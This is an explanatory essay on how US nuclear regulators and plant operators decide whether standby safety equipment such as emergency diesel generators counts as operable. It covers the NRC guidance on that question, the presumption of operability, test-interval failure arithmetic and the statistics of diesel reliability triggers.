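# Evidence Standards for Declaring a Safety-Critical System Operable or Failed

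## What it means for a safeguard to be operable

A safeguard is equipment, software or a procedure intended to prevent or limit an accident. Many safeguards stand idle for nearly all of their service lives. An emergency diesel generator at a nuclear power plant does nothing until the plant loses its normal electricity supply, and a relief valve stays shut until the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Engineers use the term "demand" for an event that requires a safeguard to act. A standby machine can seize or corrode without anyone noticing, because it is not running and so cannot reveal the fault by stopping. Such a latent failure stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it.

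People who run hazardous plants therefore have to use tests, instrument readings, maintenance records and the history of similar machines to infer whether a standby safeguard would work. They need a rule for how much of this evidence is enough to keep running the plant. Operators of chemical plants, drilling rigs and spacecraft need such a rule, as do developers who build safety measures around AI systems. The United States nuclear industry has worked under a written, public rule for more than four decades. Its central term is "operable", and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, publishes the guidance on what the term means.

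The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), the Inspection Manual chapter that inspectors use to review a plant's decisions, shows how indirect the evidence of operability can be. Suppose reports from other plants reveal that a small part inside a machine tends to fail, and nobody can see the part once the machine is installed. Engineers may look for the downstream effects a broken part would cause, and count their absence as evidence that the machine is operable. If a broken part would give no sign, they may compare the machine's run time, operating cycles and maintenance history with those of similar machines at other units.

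### What the licence requires

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.36, requires every operating licence for a US power reactor to include technical specifications, which are binding rules on how the plant may run. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text for inspectors, lists their contents: safety limits on important process variables, settings for automatic protective devices, limiting conditions for operation, surveillance requirements and administrative controls.

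A limiting condition for operation is defined in regulation as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation", a phrase the NRC's *Operability Guidance* repeats. Most of a plant's many thousands of valves, instruments and other components have no limiting condition of their own. The regulation requires one for control-room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the reactor coolant boundary, the starting conditions assumed in the accident analysis, equipment on the main path to stopping or limiting an accident, and anything else that operating experience or risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

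If the plant fails to meet a limiting condition, its operators must shut the reactor down or take the remedial steps that the specifications permit, called required actions. Each action has a completion time, the time the plant may run with the condition unmet before the operators must take the next step, often a shutdown.

A plant can be allowed time for repairs because of a design rule called the single failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still be able to do its job after any one component has failed. Designers usually satisfy it with at least two redundant trains, parallel sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. With one train out of service, the plant still has its protection but no spare. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all reactor licensees, describes the completion time as "a temporary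 relaxation of the single failure criterion", granted to give the plant a limited period to make repairs.

The model specifications attached to that letter limited how long a plant could run with safety equipment out of service. A plant with two emergency diesel generators could run for 72 hours with one of them out, or for 24 hours with both of its connections to the outside grid out. A pressurized-water plant that lost both of its containment spray systems got no repair allowance. Unless the operators restored the equipment first, they had to bring the reactor to hot standby within 1 hour, to hot shutdown within the next 6 and to cold shutdown within the following 30. These limits date from 1980, and the NRC now also lets plants use risk models to calculate longer completion times.

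Having one train out of service does not breach a plant's design criteria. The NRC explains that the design still provides the redundancy, because the criteria apply to what the owner built, while technical specifications govern current operation.

Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that the licence requires at set intervals. Some of these tests temporarily prevent equipment from responding to a real emergency, for example by changing its line-up. Operators must then declare the equipment inoperable for as long as the test disables it, even if nothing is wrong with it.

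### The definition, part by part

The standard technical specifications, which many plants use as a template for their own, define equipment as operable when it is "capable of performing its specified safety function(s)". The instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling and seal water, lubrication and other auxiliaries it needs for that function must also be able to do their supporting jobs. The wording varies slightly between plants, and each plant's own specifications govern.

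*Capable* refers to what the equipment would do in an accident, and the definition assumes that the accident happens. An estimate that the accident is very unlikely therefore does not show that the equipment is operable. The safety analysis also specifies how fast the equipment must start, what physical conditions it must work in, and how long it must keep working (its mission time). A pump that starts on time but overheats halfway through its mission time is inoperable. So is a pump that the accident itself would destroy. If the pipe break that the pump must respond to would whip the broken pipe into it, the pump is inoperable even if it runs well in tests.

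The term *specified safety function* limits the question of operability to a particular task in the plant's licensing basis, which is the body of NRC requirements and plant-specific design information that applies to that plant. In an NRC example, a reactor water cleanup system keeps the chemistry of the reactor water within limits and may also have to seal off an opening in the containment if the system's room gets too hot. Only the sealing is a safety function, so a system that purifies poorly but would still close its valves can still be operable, even though it needs repair.

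The clause on support systems has the widest reach. It caused trouble in 1980 because, under a literal reading, one failed diesel generator made every pump, valve and fan connected to it inoperable, and each would have started its own time limit. The NRC prevented this with a special provision. Equipment that had lost only its emergency power source still counted as operable, provided that its normal source worked and all its redundant counterparts were operable. If either requirement was not met, the plant had to shut down. Later standard specifications kept a similar provision. When a support system has its own limiting condition, operators normally follow the required actions for that system alone. If it has none, they must determine whether the equipment that depends on it can still do its job.

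Whether a safeguard is operable can depend on the season. The NRC gives the example of a ventilation system that safety equipment needs in summer but not in winter. A broken fan in that system would make a pump inoperable in July but not in January. Losing the electrical heating that keeps pipes warm has the opposite effect. A plant that relies on such reasoning must check periodically that it still holds, and must also restore the support system in a timely manner.

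The training manual requires operable equipment to work across the full range of conditions in its design, but lets a diesel generator with a failed room cooler stay operable if analysis shows that the cooler is unnecessary at the current outdoor temperature. These two statements are consistent only if "operable" means able to do the job under the conditions the equipment would meet if the accident happened now. However, in Generic Letter 91-18, the NRC (1991) told inspectors to treat a badly degraded system as inoperable once it could no longer perform with reasonable assurance or reliability, even if it could still perform at that moment.

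### Functional, available, reliable, conforming

Plant staff use several words besides "operable" for equipment in good order, and the words are easy to confuse. A machine can be inoperable even when one of these other words describes it, or operable when one does not.

For many years, "functional" was the equivalent of "operable" for equipment outside the technical specifications, such as items that appear only in the fire protection or emergency plan. When the NRC rewrote its chapter in 2019, it removed "functionality" from the title and definitions. The distinction still matters in practice because the loss of a support system outside the specifications can make a system within them inoperable.

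*Available* is a term from maintenance tracking and risk models. Availability is the share of time, over a period of up to three years in some cases, in which nobody has taken the system out of service. It also requires less proof than operability, since staff will often call a system available if it is more likely than not to work. According to the NRC, many plants count a diesel generator as available as soon as the maintenance crew clears its tags, though it cannot be operable until it passes its surveillance test. Until then, the diesel counts as working in the risk model but not under the licence. The same difference arises when workers remove a flood or missile barrier. The machine behind it would probably run, but the plant has lost a protection that the design assumes.

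*Reliable* describes how often equipment works over many demands. Suppose a type of diesel fails to start twice in a hundred attempts. That figure helps with planning maintenance and calculating risk, but it cannot show whether the diesel in the next room is operable this afternoon. Nor can that machine's own record, good or poor, since even a diesel that has never failed may have seized last night.

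*Conforming*, or "fully qualified", means that equipment meets every code, design criterion and commitment in the licensing basis. Operability is a less demanding standard. The training manual gives the example of a component designed to withstand 30 years of radiation. Someone then finds an error in the analysis, which supports only 15 years. The component no longer conforms, but it can still be operable if it can tolerate the dose it has received so far, and the plant may keep running while the owner corrects the problem. In 1991 the NRC explained that it kept the two questions separate so that the decision about safety today would not have to wait for a plan to restore full qualification.

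A station battery can be operable even when it breaches a federal safety regulation. The station blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, deals with the loss of all alternating-current power. The NRC notes that a battery that falls short of this rule does not necessarily fail the limiting condition for direct-current power, because meeting the rule may not be part of the function that the limiting condition protects. A plant can therefore satisfy every limiting condition in its licence and still violate a safety regulation, and "operable" was never meant as a judgment on the safety of the whole plant.

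The separation has exceptions. The NRC treats the engineering code's acceptance standards as the minimum for operability for the most important pressure-retaining components, those in the reactor coolant boundary. A flaw in one of these components that exceeds the standards makes the component inoperable, unless it meets an alternative that the NRC has accepted.

### Two states, and one person who decides

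A plant's engineers may be unsure whether a machine would work, but the licence has no category for their uncertainty. The NRC wrote in 1991 that "'Indeterminate' is not a recognized state of operability," and the 2019 chapter keeps the rule. This follows from the structure of the licence, which lets operators run the plant while they meet a limiting condition and gives them a time limit to act when they don't. A third state would need its own time limit. Without one, a plant could run for weeks on a safeguard that nobody was willing to vouch for.

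The rule leaves some cases in doubt, so the guidance has to set a default for them. Under the 1991 letter, operators could treat questionable equipment as operable during an investigation only if they reasonably expected the investigation to confirm that it was. Otherwise they had to declare it inoperable at once, though they could reverse the declaration later. The NRC expected operators to decide immediately in most cases and within about 24 hours in most of the others. The 2019 wording is looser. It sets no deadline in hours, and plants are to collect any missing information that could change the conclusion and then decide promptly. Equipment keeps its operable status until enough contrary evidence appears, which gives a plant more room to keep running while it investigates a problem.

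The standard for the decision is reasonable assurance, which means a high degree of confidence but not certainty. Equipment may therefore remain operable after its chance of failure has increased, as long as confidence in it is still high. The labels "operable" and "inoperable" each cover a wide range of conditions. An operable diesel can be fresh from overhaul or have a mildly worrying bearing temperature, and an inoperable one may be disassembled or only missing a test.

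A licensed senior reactor operator on the current shift makes the formal decision, called an operability determination. Engineers and licensing staff may write the analysis, but the senior operator approves it. The NRC assigns the decision this way because the shift crew has overall control of the plant and must know the condition of its equipment at all times. The arrangement is also practical, because declaring a system inoperable can start a shutdown sequence whose first deadline is an hour away, and the people who would carry it out are in the control room even at night, when the engineering staff are at home.

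A weakness of this arrangement is that the senior operator works for the company that loses money when the reactor stops, and often depends on colleagues' calculations with little time to check them. NRC inspectors review these decisions and can challenge them, but do not make them.

### From the 1980 letter to the present chapter

The NRC's letter of April 1980 began by describing a gap in the specifications. With few exceptions, the limiting conditions covered only one piece of equipment being out at a time, because there were too many possible combinations of outages to list. The NRC relied on the definition of "operable" to cover those combinations. After finding that some licensees had misunderstood the term, it gave all licensees 30 days to propose amendments that incorporated the definition.

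The NRC wrote the guidance in Generic Letter 91-18 of November 1991 for its own inspectors, who had been applying the idea of operability inconsistently. It sent copies to the plants for information, with no action required. The NRC reissued a later version as Inspection Manual Chapter 0326 in January 2014, withdrew the 1991 letter in 2016, and completely rewrote the chapter with effect from 1 October 2019. The 2019 text was still current as of 13 July 2026, according to the manual's contents list (NRC, 2026).

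The regulations behind the chapter may change sooner. On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor rules, including Part 50, which contains section 50.36. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes measures including changes to the rules on design changes, siting, quality assurance and licence renewal. It reports that the agency wants to give its commissioners a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

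## When equipment may be presumed to work

If a diesel generator passes its monthly test on the 1st and nobody has run it since, the licence still requires its operators to count it as either operable or inoperable on the 15th. They can't simply test it every day, because many tests take the equipment out of service. Under the NRC's presumption of operability, once the senior operator on shift has declared equipment operable, it is reasonable to assume that it will remain so "absent contrary information". The technical specifications as a whole depend on this presumption.

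The plant's owner has to make a fresh case that equipment works only when operators can no longer presume that it does. Operators must then collect evidence that meets the standard of reasonable assurance, the high degree of confidence described earlier.

The NRC does not assign a probability to "high degree of confidence". One senior operator might require 99% certainty and another only 90%, and both could claim to be applying the standard as written. They also can't take a figure from the plant's risk model, because the NRC excludes the model's concept of availability from operability decisions.

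In a draft for a public meeting in August 2019, the NRC wrote that the presumption and reasonable assurance "do not coexist". But the same draft described periodic surveillance tests as providing reasonable assurance, and plants run those tests while the presumption holds, so the two statements were hard to reconcile. The final version keeps the two concepts distinct but drops the claim that they do not coexist. Equipment presumed to work usually has some evidence behind it, though its owner does not have to make a case from that evidence.

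### From a finding to a decision

The process begins with routine monitoring, in which operators walk their rounds, read logs, respond to alarms and run the required tests. Design reviews, audits, maintenance, supplier reports and allegations also reveal problems, and the NRC lists 17 such activities for its inspectors. It calls anything they find a "condition", a term that covers both a worn shaft and a mistake in a calculation.

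Plant staff then use what they know at the time to assess, without undue delay, how the condition affects the safety function. They can record the assessment with as little as a log entry or a ticked box. If the equipment has plainly failed, for example because it has lost power or failed a required test, the operators declare it inoperable without further analysis.

In less obvious cases, the senior operator decides whether the condition has a "substantive functional impact", which the NRC explains only as a non-trivial impact. The impact counts if the condition causes it during the required mission time, or would be expected to cause it in an accident that calls on the equipment. If there is no such impact, the equipment is still presumed to work, and the plant handles the condition through its corrective action program, which it uses to record and repair faults. A question, a concern or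 the mere existence of a condition does not automatically end the presumption.

If the impact is substantive, the presumption lapses and the plant begins a formal operability determination. The owner must then supply an additional basis for treating the equipment as operable, but the lapse does not make the equipment inoperable.

A machine can suffer a substantive impact on its function and still be operable, usually because of design margin. Suppose the accident analysis requires a pump to deliver 500 gallons a minute. The pump delivered 600 when new, and wear has reduced that to 530. The loss is substantive, but the pump can still do its job. The determination has to show that the figure of 530 is sound and that further wear won't take the pump below 500 before the end of its mission time.

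A determination normally identifies the affected equipment, any similar equipment with the same condition, the function in question and how the condition affects it. It may draw on analysis, a full or partial test, operating experience or engineering judgement. Staff may also rely on a compensatory measure, an interim step that keeps equipment operable or makes it operable again, such as having an operator do an automatic control's job by hand. The senior operator then declares the equipment operable or inoperable. If later evidence undermines a declaration of "operable", the plant must reverse it.

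A formal determination needs enough written detail for a specialist in the field to understand its basis and for others to review it independently. When staff continue to presume that the equipment works, the plant's own procedures govern how much they write down, and the NRC accepts that they may not formally document their reasons at all.

### The hot bearing, the defect notice and the failure elsewhere

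In the NRC's fullest example, staff notice during a surveillance test that a bearing in an emergency diesel generator is running hot. The senior operator decides that the generator can still be presumed to work. An inspector then finds something the operator did not consider, such as a rise in bearing temperature from one test to the next, or a limit in the manufacturer's manual that is below the temperature at which the plant's alarm sounds.

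Either discovery changes what the reading means. In the second case, the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the bearing is within the manufacturer's limit, since the bearing could already exceed that limit without setting the alarm off. The inspector should take the evidence to the plant and make sure that an operability determination addresses it. The diesel may still be operable, but its owner now has to show that the bearing would last through an emergency.

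The next example, which the NRC added after the August draft, concerns defect notices. Federal rules known as Part 21 require companies to report certain defects in nuclear equipment. If such a notice describes a defective component and names a particular plant, and that plant has installed the component, the presumption "may be lost". The word "may" leaves room for defects that don't affect the safety function. A plant that has the component only in its warehouse has no determination to make. The example does not cover a plant that has installed the component but is not named in the notice, and such a plant would presumably treat the notice as news of a problem elsewhere.

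The remaining example, the hidden internal part described earlier, concerns news from elsewhere. The plant may investigate through its corrective action program, and the equipment is still presumed to work in the meantime. If the search for side effects and the comparison with similar machines produce too little evidence to question that presumption, the plant does not make a formal determination.

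The NRC's draft had plants compare their own machine with the one that failed, while the final text refers more generally to similar equipment at other operating units. A comparison with the failed machine is more informative. If that machine broke after 4,000 hours and the plant's own has run for 5,000, the plant has reason for concern, which a comparison with healthy machines could easily hide.

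### What an inspector needs in order to object

NRC inspectors can ask a plant to explain any of these decisions, but asking does not change the equipment's status. The NRC expects an inspector who challenges a senior operator's determination to bring "credible technical evidence" that is new, or different from what the plant has already assessed. This evidence can come from manuals, operating data, calculations or experience at other plants.

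Read literally, this means it is not enough for an inspector to look at the same temperature chart as the operator and find it more alarming. The inspector can still take the disagreement to the plant's management and then to NRC supervisors. If the NRC's regional staff and its headquarters reactor office disagree about whether the equipment is operable, the regional administrator decides.

The requirement means that plants do not have to reopen a decision every time somebody is uneasy. Its drawback is that the plant holds most of the evidence. If the senior operator decided that the presumption still held, there may be no written reasoning for the inspector to examine, and the inspector has to work out independently which data the operator overlooked. The NRC tries to offset this by telling inspectors to engage actively with plant staff when they review such decisions.

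The NRC's *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), in force since July, requires inspectors to review a sample of cases every year, with a minimum of 13 at most sites with one reactor, 17 at those with two and 20 at those with three. Inspectors can find cases in shift logs, urgent work orders and lists of postponed modifications, so they can review problems for which the plant hasn't written a determination. Among other things, they check that the plant has looked beyond the most prominent symptoms.

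### Is the presumption justified?

The NRC doesn't set out a formal argument for the presumption, but its reasoning seems to need these premises:

1. The equipment worked when the plant last tested or assessed it.
2. Nothing since then suggests that its condition has changed.
3. Equipment of this kind rarely fails between tests.

If all of them are true, it is reasonable to treat the equipment as working today, but the NRC gives examples of how each can be false.

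How strongly a passed test supports the premise that the equipment worked depends on how closely the test resembled the real job. The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), an earlier edition of the chapter, described a diesel generator that passes its monthly test while bearing vibration readings show that it would not last for its 30-day (720-hour) mission time. Each test runs for only a few hours, so the diesel might pass several more before failing one. No rule required the plant to record vibration, but once it had the data, it had to assess operability immediately.

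The premise can also be false from the start. The pump discussed earlier could pass every routine test even though a broken pipe would destroy it in the accident it is meant to handle. The NRC expects people to find such faults mostly when they re-examine the plant's design or identify a new way for equipment to fail.

The wording of the presumption has changed on this point. In 2015 the NRC tied it to an earlier verification, such as a test or a determination, which it said "provides that assurance". A plant that had lost the record of a test could still rely on the presumption if other evidence, such as log entries, proved that the test had succeeded. The 2019 text bases the presumption on the senior operator's declaration. A test normally supports that declaration, but if the declaration was wrong, the equipment is still presumed to work until contrary evidence appears.

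The strength of the premise that nothing has changed depends on how likely operators would be to notice a change. Suppose that 2% of machines fail between tests, and that the plant's rounds and alarms would reveal 90% of those failures with no false alarms. If the interval passes without any sign of trouble, the chance that a given machine has failed drops to about 0.2%. If the rounds and alarms would reveal none of the failures, the chance is still 2%. Plants most need the presumption for standby machines with hidden internal parts, which are closer to the second case.

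"Nothing" also has a special meaning here, because the presumption still holds after people notice a problem if the senior operator judges its effect to be trivial. This is sensible for a single loose bracket, but riskier when a machine develops several small faults over a year and different people assess them one at a time, because their combined effect may not be trivial.

The premise that failures between tests are rare is a claim about a whole population of machines, and it depends on the length of the test interval as well as the quality of the equipment. It may hold for years and then stop holding for one model when a supplier changes a part. A defect notice or a failure at another plant therefore matters even when the local machine still looks perfect, because it weakens the reason for thinking that such machines seldom fail. The default's reliance on how often equipment fails is also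 a little awkward, since a good reliability record cannot by itself establish that a particular machine is operable.

The presumption is still reasonable, because a plant has thousands of components and could not run if its staff had to prove every few hours that each one worked. It is well founded for equipment that operators test often and under realistic conditions, and whose faults are usually noticeable. It is much weaker for equipment that they test rarely and whose faults are hidden, yet both have the same status under the rule.

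### What changed between 2015 and 2019

The NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Resolution of Degraded or Nonconforming Conditions* (2008) calls the standard of proof "reasonable expectation", and the NRC used the same term and definition in 2015. The 2019 chapter calls it "reasonable assurance" but keeps the main sentences of the definition. The NRC tells inspectors that plants may keep using the old name.

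The final text omits two stricter sentences. The 2008 and 2015 editions called reasonable expectation "a high standard", and the August 2019 draft used the same words for reasonable assurance. The new definitions also leave out the old instruction to treat badly degraded equipment as inoperable even if it could still work at that instant. The remaining language can probably support the same result, since equipment on the verge of failure does not justify a high degree of confidence, but an inspector making that argument now has less explicit text to cite.

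The trigger for a determination changed much more. In 2015 the NRC listed three circumstances that required one:

- a degraded condition, meaning that the equipment's qualification or capability had declined
- a nonconforming condition, meaning a failure to meet the licensing basis or a loss of quality through, for example, faulty design or construction
- the discovery of a condition that nobody had analysed

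Missing qualification paperwork could count as a nonconforming condition. The guidance was unclear about whether such a condition always required an operability determination. One passage called for a determination only when the condition put operability in doubt, while another called for one immediately whenever equipment covered by the technical specifications was degraded or nonconforming.

Under the 2019 text, a determination begins only when a substantive functional impact ends the presumption. Missing paperwork no longer triggers one unless it indicates a real effect on what the equipment can do. The NRC also removed the old two-stage procedure, in which operators made an immediate determination from the best information available and, if necessary, a "prompt" one once they had more information. According to the NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019), the rewrite replaced the November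 2017 edition and also cut the material on corrective action. A separate quality-assurance regulation still requires plants to correct their faults.

The argument for the new trigger is that the old one could take up a senior operator's time with discrepancies that had no bearing on safety. The old procedure was not always thorough either, since the NRC accepted a ticked box as the record of an immediate determination. The drawback of the change is that much now depends on the first, informal assessment. In that assessment, operators decide whether a condition has a substantive impact on function, which is most of what a determination would decide, and they can now do so with less documentation.

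An NRC status report listed progress towards using an industry document, NEI 18-03, to achieve "predictability and consistency in operability determinations". The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, was writing the document. The NRC's *Jun 28, 2018 NEI Operability and ICM 0326 Revision* (2018), a list of meeting papers, includes a 34-page draft of it and a comparison with the NRC's own chapter. In October 2018, the NRC held another meeting to give feedback on the "entry criteria", the conditions that trigger a determination (NRC, 2018). *Summary of August 1, 2019, Meeting Between the NRC Staff and NEI* (Otto, 2019) records that the two sides discussed their revised texts again.

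NEI wanted to limit "specified safety function" to functions of "controlling importance to safety" that the accident analysis assumes, but at a meeting in April 2019, NRC staff repeated that they would use their own "more inclusive definition". The definition matters for the presumption because fewer conditions can have a substantive impact on a narrowly defined function.

An industry paper, *Relationship Between Natural Phenomena Protection Design Features and Operability*, applies the narrow reading even to equipment that lacks required protection against natural events. According to the paper, a diesel generator found to lack required protection against tornado debris remains operable unless the technical specifications explicitly require that protection or a tornado disables the generator. Otherwise, the missing protection is a design deficiency for the corrective action program. The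 paper compares this with the accepted rule that a pump may need room cooling in July but not in January, and adds that studies have found the risk from natural events to be low compared with other risks at a plant.

The comparison with room cooling is imperfect because summer is predictable, so a plant can restore its cooling in time, while a tornado may leave only minutes to act. The 2019 chapter also does not go as far as the paper's conclusion. The NRC requires the plant to evaluate how a failure to meet the design rule on natural phenomena affects the safety function, and the result may be "inoperable".

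Critics outside the industry worried instead that the NRC lacked sufficient guidance on when problems justify shutting a reactor down. Lochbaum (2013), in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, recalled that the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, had faulted the NRC for this in 1997, and argued that the problem remained nearly 16 years later. The rewrite came six years after his paper. It gives plants a clearer rule for when to begin a determination but still doesn't specify how much confidence they can lose before they must declare the equipment inoperable.

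## What a passed or failed test proves

Equipment that fails a surveillance test counts as inoperable immediately, and the completion time starts to run. A pass is much weaker evidence. Operators can learn very little from a single pass about how often the equipment would fail over many uses.

The NRC applies the rule on failed tests even to a pump that could still do its job. Plants test many pumps and valves under a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which sets a "required action range" for measurements such as flow or closing time. These limits can be stricter than those in the accident analysis. Where the code is part of a plant's surveillance requirements, the operators must declare a pump inoperable as soon as they recognise that its data fall in that range. The code gives staff some time to analyse test results, but the NRC does not let them delay the declaration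 while they do so. Engineers may then show by analysis that the pump is good enough as it is, set a new range and decide again whether it is operable.

If test data look wrong and nobody can tell why, staff must attribute the problem to the pump or valve rather than the gauge, then assess whether they can still presume that the equipment works. They may recalibrate the instruments and repeat a failed test only after declaring the equipment inoperable. However, if an instrument is obviously malfunctioning during the test, they can stop and fix it first.

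Passes and failures should be treated differently for two reasons. The first is that a stuck valve normally stays stuck until somebody repairs it, whereas a working valve may stick after the test, so the evidence from a pass weakens over time in a way that the evidence from a failure does not. The second is that a wrong "fail" leads to an unnecessary repair or shutdown, while a wrong "pass" leaves the plant without a protection that everyone believes it has.

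A single pass or failure is weak evidence of reliability, though. A diesel generator that works 95% of the time will fail one test in 20 on average, and one that works only half the time will still pass half its tests. One failure is enough to take a generator out of service, but it takes many more results to show whether it is unreliable.

### How hidden failures build up between tests

A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails when needed in an emergency. Reliability engineers estimate this probability from the rate at which latent failures occur, λ, and the time between tests, τ.

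Suppose a test has just shown that a valve works. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance that the valve has failed by some later time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance climbs in nearly a straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency could come at any moment in between, so the average chance of finding the valve failed is half the final value:

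average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

A failure is as likely to happen early in the test interval as late, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average. The formula holds only if every test reveals every failure, repairs are quick and complete, and staff run each test on time. Licences do allow some leeway when staff miss a test.

A valve with a latent failure rate of two per million hours, tested once a year (every 8,760 hours), has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.009. The probability rises over the year and is about 0.018 on the day before the test.

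Process plants compare such figures with the safety integrity levels (SILs) in two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. For a safeguard that has to act no more than once a year, both use these bands:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand |
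|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

At 0.009, the valve falls just inside the SIL 2 range. That number alone would not qualify it for SIL 2, because the standards also set requirements for design and for avoiding systematic mistakes.

The calculation so far assumes perfect test coverage, meaning the test reveals every latent failure. Suppose the yearly test reveals only 90% of them, and the rest stay hidden until the plant replaces the valve after 15 years. The failures the test can reveal contribute 0.9 × 0.00876, or about 0.008. The others occur at a tenth of the total rate, but their interval is effectively 15 years, or 131,400 hours, so they contribute more: 0.0000002 × 131,400 / 2, or about 0.013. The total is about 0.021, which drops the valve to SIL 1.

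More frequent testing barely helps with this. If the plant ran the same test every month, the visible failures would contribute less than 0.001, but the hidden ones would still contribute 0.013, so the valve would remain in SIL 1 despite 12 times as many tests. To return it to SIL 2 with yearly tests, the plant would need to add a complete test, or an overhaul that exposed the hidden failures, about every 28 months.

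Nobody can tell a test's coverage from its results, since a test with 90% coverage and a test with 100% coverage both produce mostly passes. A gap in coverage let a failed valve at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama go unnoticed until 2010. One way to narrow the gap is to test under realistic conditions. The NRC prefers tests in the configuration and conditions that the system would face in an emergency. Where such a test would be unsafe, the NRC accepts a different one, with pass limits that engineers extrapolate from the test conditions to the real ones, so the result is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

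### What a run of passes shows

A valve failure rate of two per million hours is one failure in about 57 years, so a plant can't establish it by watching its own valve. The evidence has to come from many similar valves, and even with no failures, it would take about 170 valve-years to support that rate at 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to a record of passed tests. If a diesel fails each test with probability p, and the results are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so a diesel that fails at least 5% of the time would pass 59 straight tests less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore say that 59 straight passes support a failure probability below 5% "at 95% confidence". (58 passes are not quite enough, because the chance is then 5.1%.) This does not mean there is a 95% chance that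 the diesel is this good, which would also depend on what was known about it before the tests.

| Passes in a row | Time with monthly tests | Failure probability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | below 95% |
| 12 | 1 year | below 22% |
| 59 | about 5 years | below 5% |
| 299 | about 25 years | below 1% |

A single pass rules out little more than a machine that nearly always fails. After a longer run with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of passes approximates the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of failure. One failure raises the number of tests needed to support a 5% limit from 59 to 93. For a diesel generator tested monthly, 93 tests take nearly eight years.

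A plant with two diesels could collect 59 results in two and a half years by pooling their test results, provided that the machines are alike. It also has to assume that the failure probability stayed the same. That is plausible over two or three years but much less so over 25, by which time staff will have replaced parts, changed procedures and perhaps switched oil suppliers.

For some failures, the test record somewhat overstates the risk. A scheduled test comes at the end of the interval, after hidden failures have had a full month to build up, whereas an emergency comes halfway through on average. If all of a diesel's failures build up with time, 59 monthly tests without a failure support an average probability of failure on demand of about 2.5%, half the figure in the table. Nguyen and Kitzmiller (2016), in *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear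 Power Plants*, note that risk analysts most often treat the whole failure probability as time-related. The reduction doesn't apply to failures caused by the shock of starting, which are equally likely in a test and in an emergency.

### Counting diesel failures

The nuclear industry had to work out how many failures are too many for emergency diesels. According to the NRC's *Item B-56*, reports from operating plants showed that the diesels started about 94% of the time on average, against a goal of 99% for new plants. A 94% success rate means six times as many failures as a 99% rate, but a plant with one or two diesels would need years of tests to detect the difference.

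The NRC's *Item B-56 Diesel Reliability* describes an interim scheme in which plants would have tested each diesel at least monthly, and more often once it had failed twice or more in its last 20 demands. A suspect diesel would have had to requalify in a programme meant to pass only diesels that were at least 95% reliable. But two failures in 20 is a low threshold for extra testing. On a simple calculation, a diesel that is exactly 95% reliable would reach it in about 26% of runs of 20 demands.

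The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1989), an industry body that later became part of NEI, proposed higher thresholds in a draft appendix to NUMARC 87-00, its guidelines on station blackout. For a plant with a target reliability of 95%, the thresholds are 3 failures in the last 20 demands, 5 in the last 50 and 8 in the last 100. For a target of 97.5%, they are 3, 4 and 5. The threshold for 20 demands is the same for both targets because so few results can hardly distinguish between them. NRC staff found the appendix "in large part identical" to the corresponding parts of their own guide on diesel generators.

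If each demand is an independent trial, the binomial distribution gives the chance that a diesel reaches each trigger:

| Trigger | Diesel that is 95% reliable | Diesel that is 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 20 | 8% | 32% |
| 5 failures in 50 | 10% | 57% |
| 8 failures in 100 | 13% | 79% |

The shortest count gives the earliest warning but misses about two thirds of the diesels that fail twice as often as they should. The longest count catches most of them, but NUMARC warns that a sample of more than 100 demands could include results over four years old, which may no longer reflect the diesel's current condition.

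NUMARC's actual count adds together the failures in the last 20 attempts to start and the last 20 attempts to carry an electrical load, and pools all diesels of similar design that serve a reactor. Plants also check the count after every failure, so a sound diesel has many chances to reach a trigger by bad luck. Over 100 demands, a diesel that is 95% reliable has about a 32% chance of three or more failures in at least one of five successive blocks of 20, and also checking overlapping blocks can only raise that figure. NUMARC recognised this and set the triggers using computer simulations of such overlapping samples, balancing false alarms against missed problems.

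The definition of a failure also matters. NUMARC leaves out a test that stopped because of a protective trip that the plant would bypass in an emergency, and an operating error that staff could correct within a few minutes. It also leaves out a diesel that took slightly longer to start than the technical specifications allow, if the test showed that it would start in an emergency. A plant may therefore have to treat a result as a failed surveillance while leaving it out of the reliability count. Conversely, if maintenance workers find a fault that would have stopped the diesel from starting, the plant must add a demand and a failure to the count even though nobody tried to start it.

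The response becomes more demanding as the plant reaches more triggers. After any failure, the plant looks for the cause and checks whether it could disable several diesels at once, whether it keeps coming back, and whether the damage was severe. A plant that reaches one trigger must also review all the past failures in the count and look for weaknesses in its maintenance and testing. A plant that reaches both the 50-demand and the 100-demand triggers must consider important ways its diesels could fail that have not yet occurred there.

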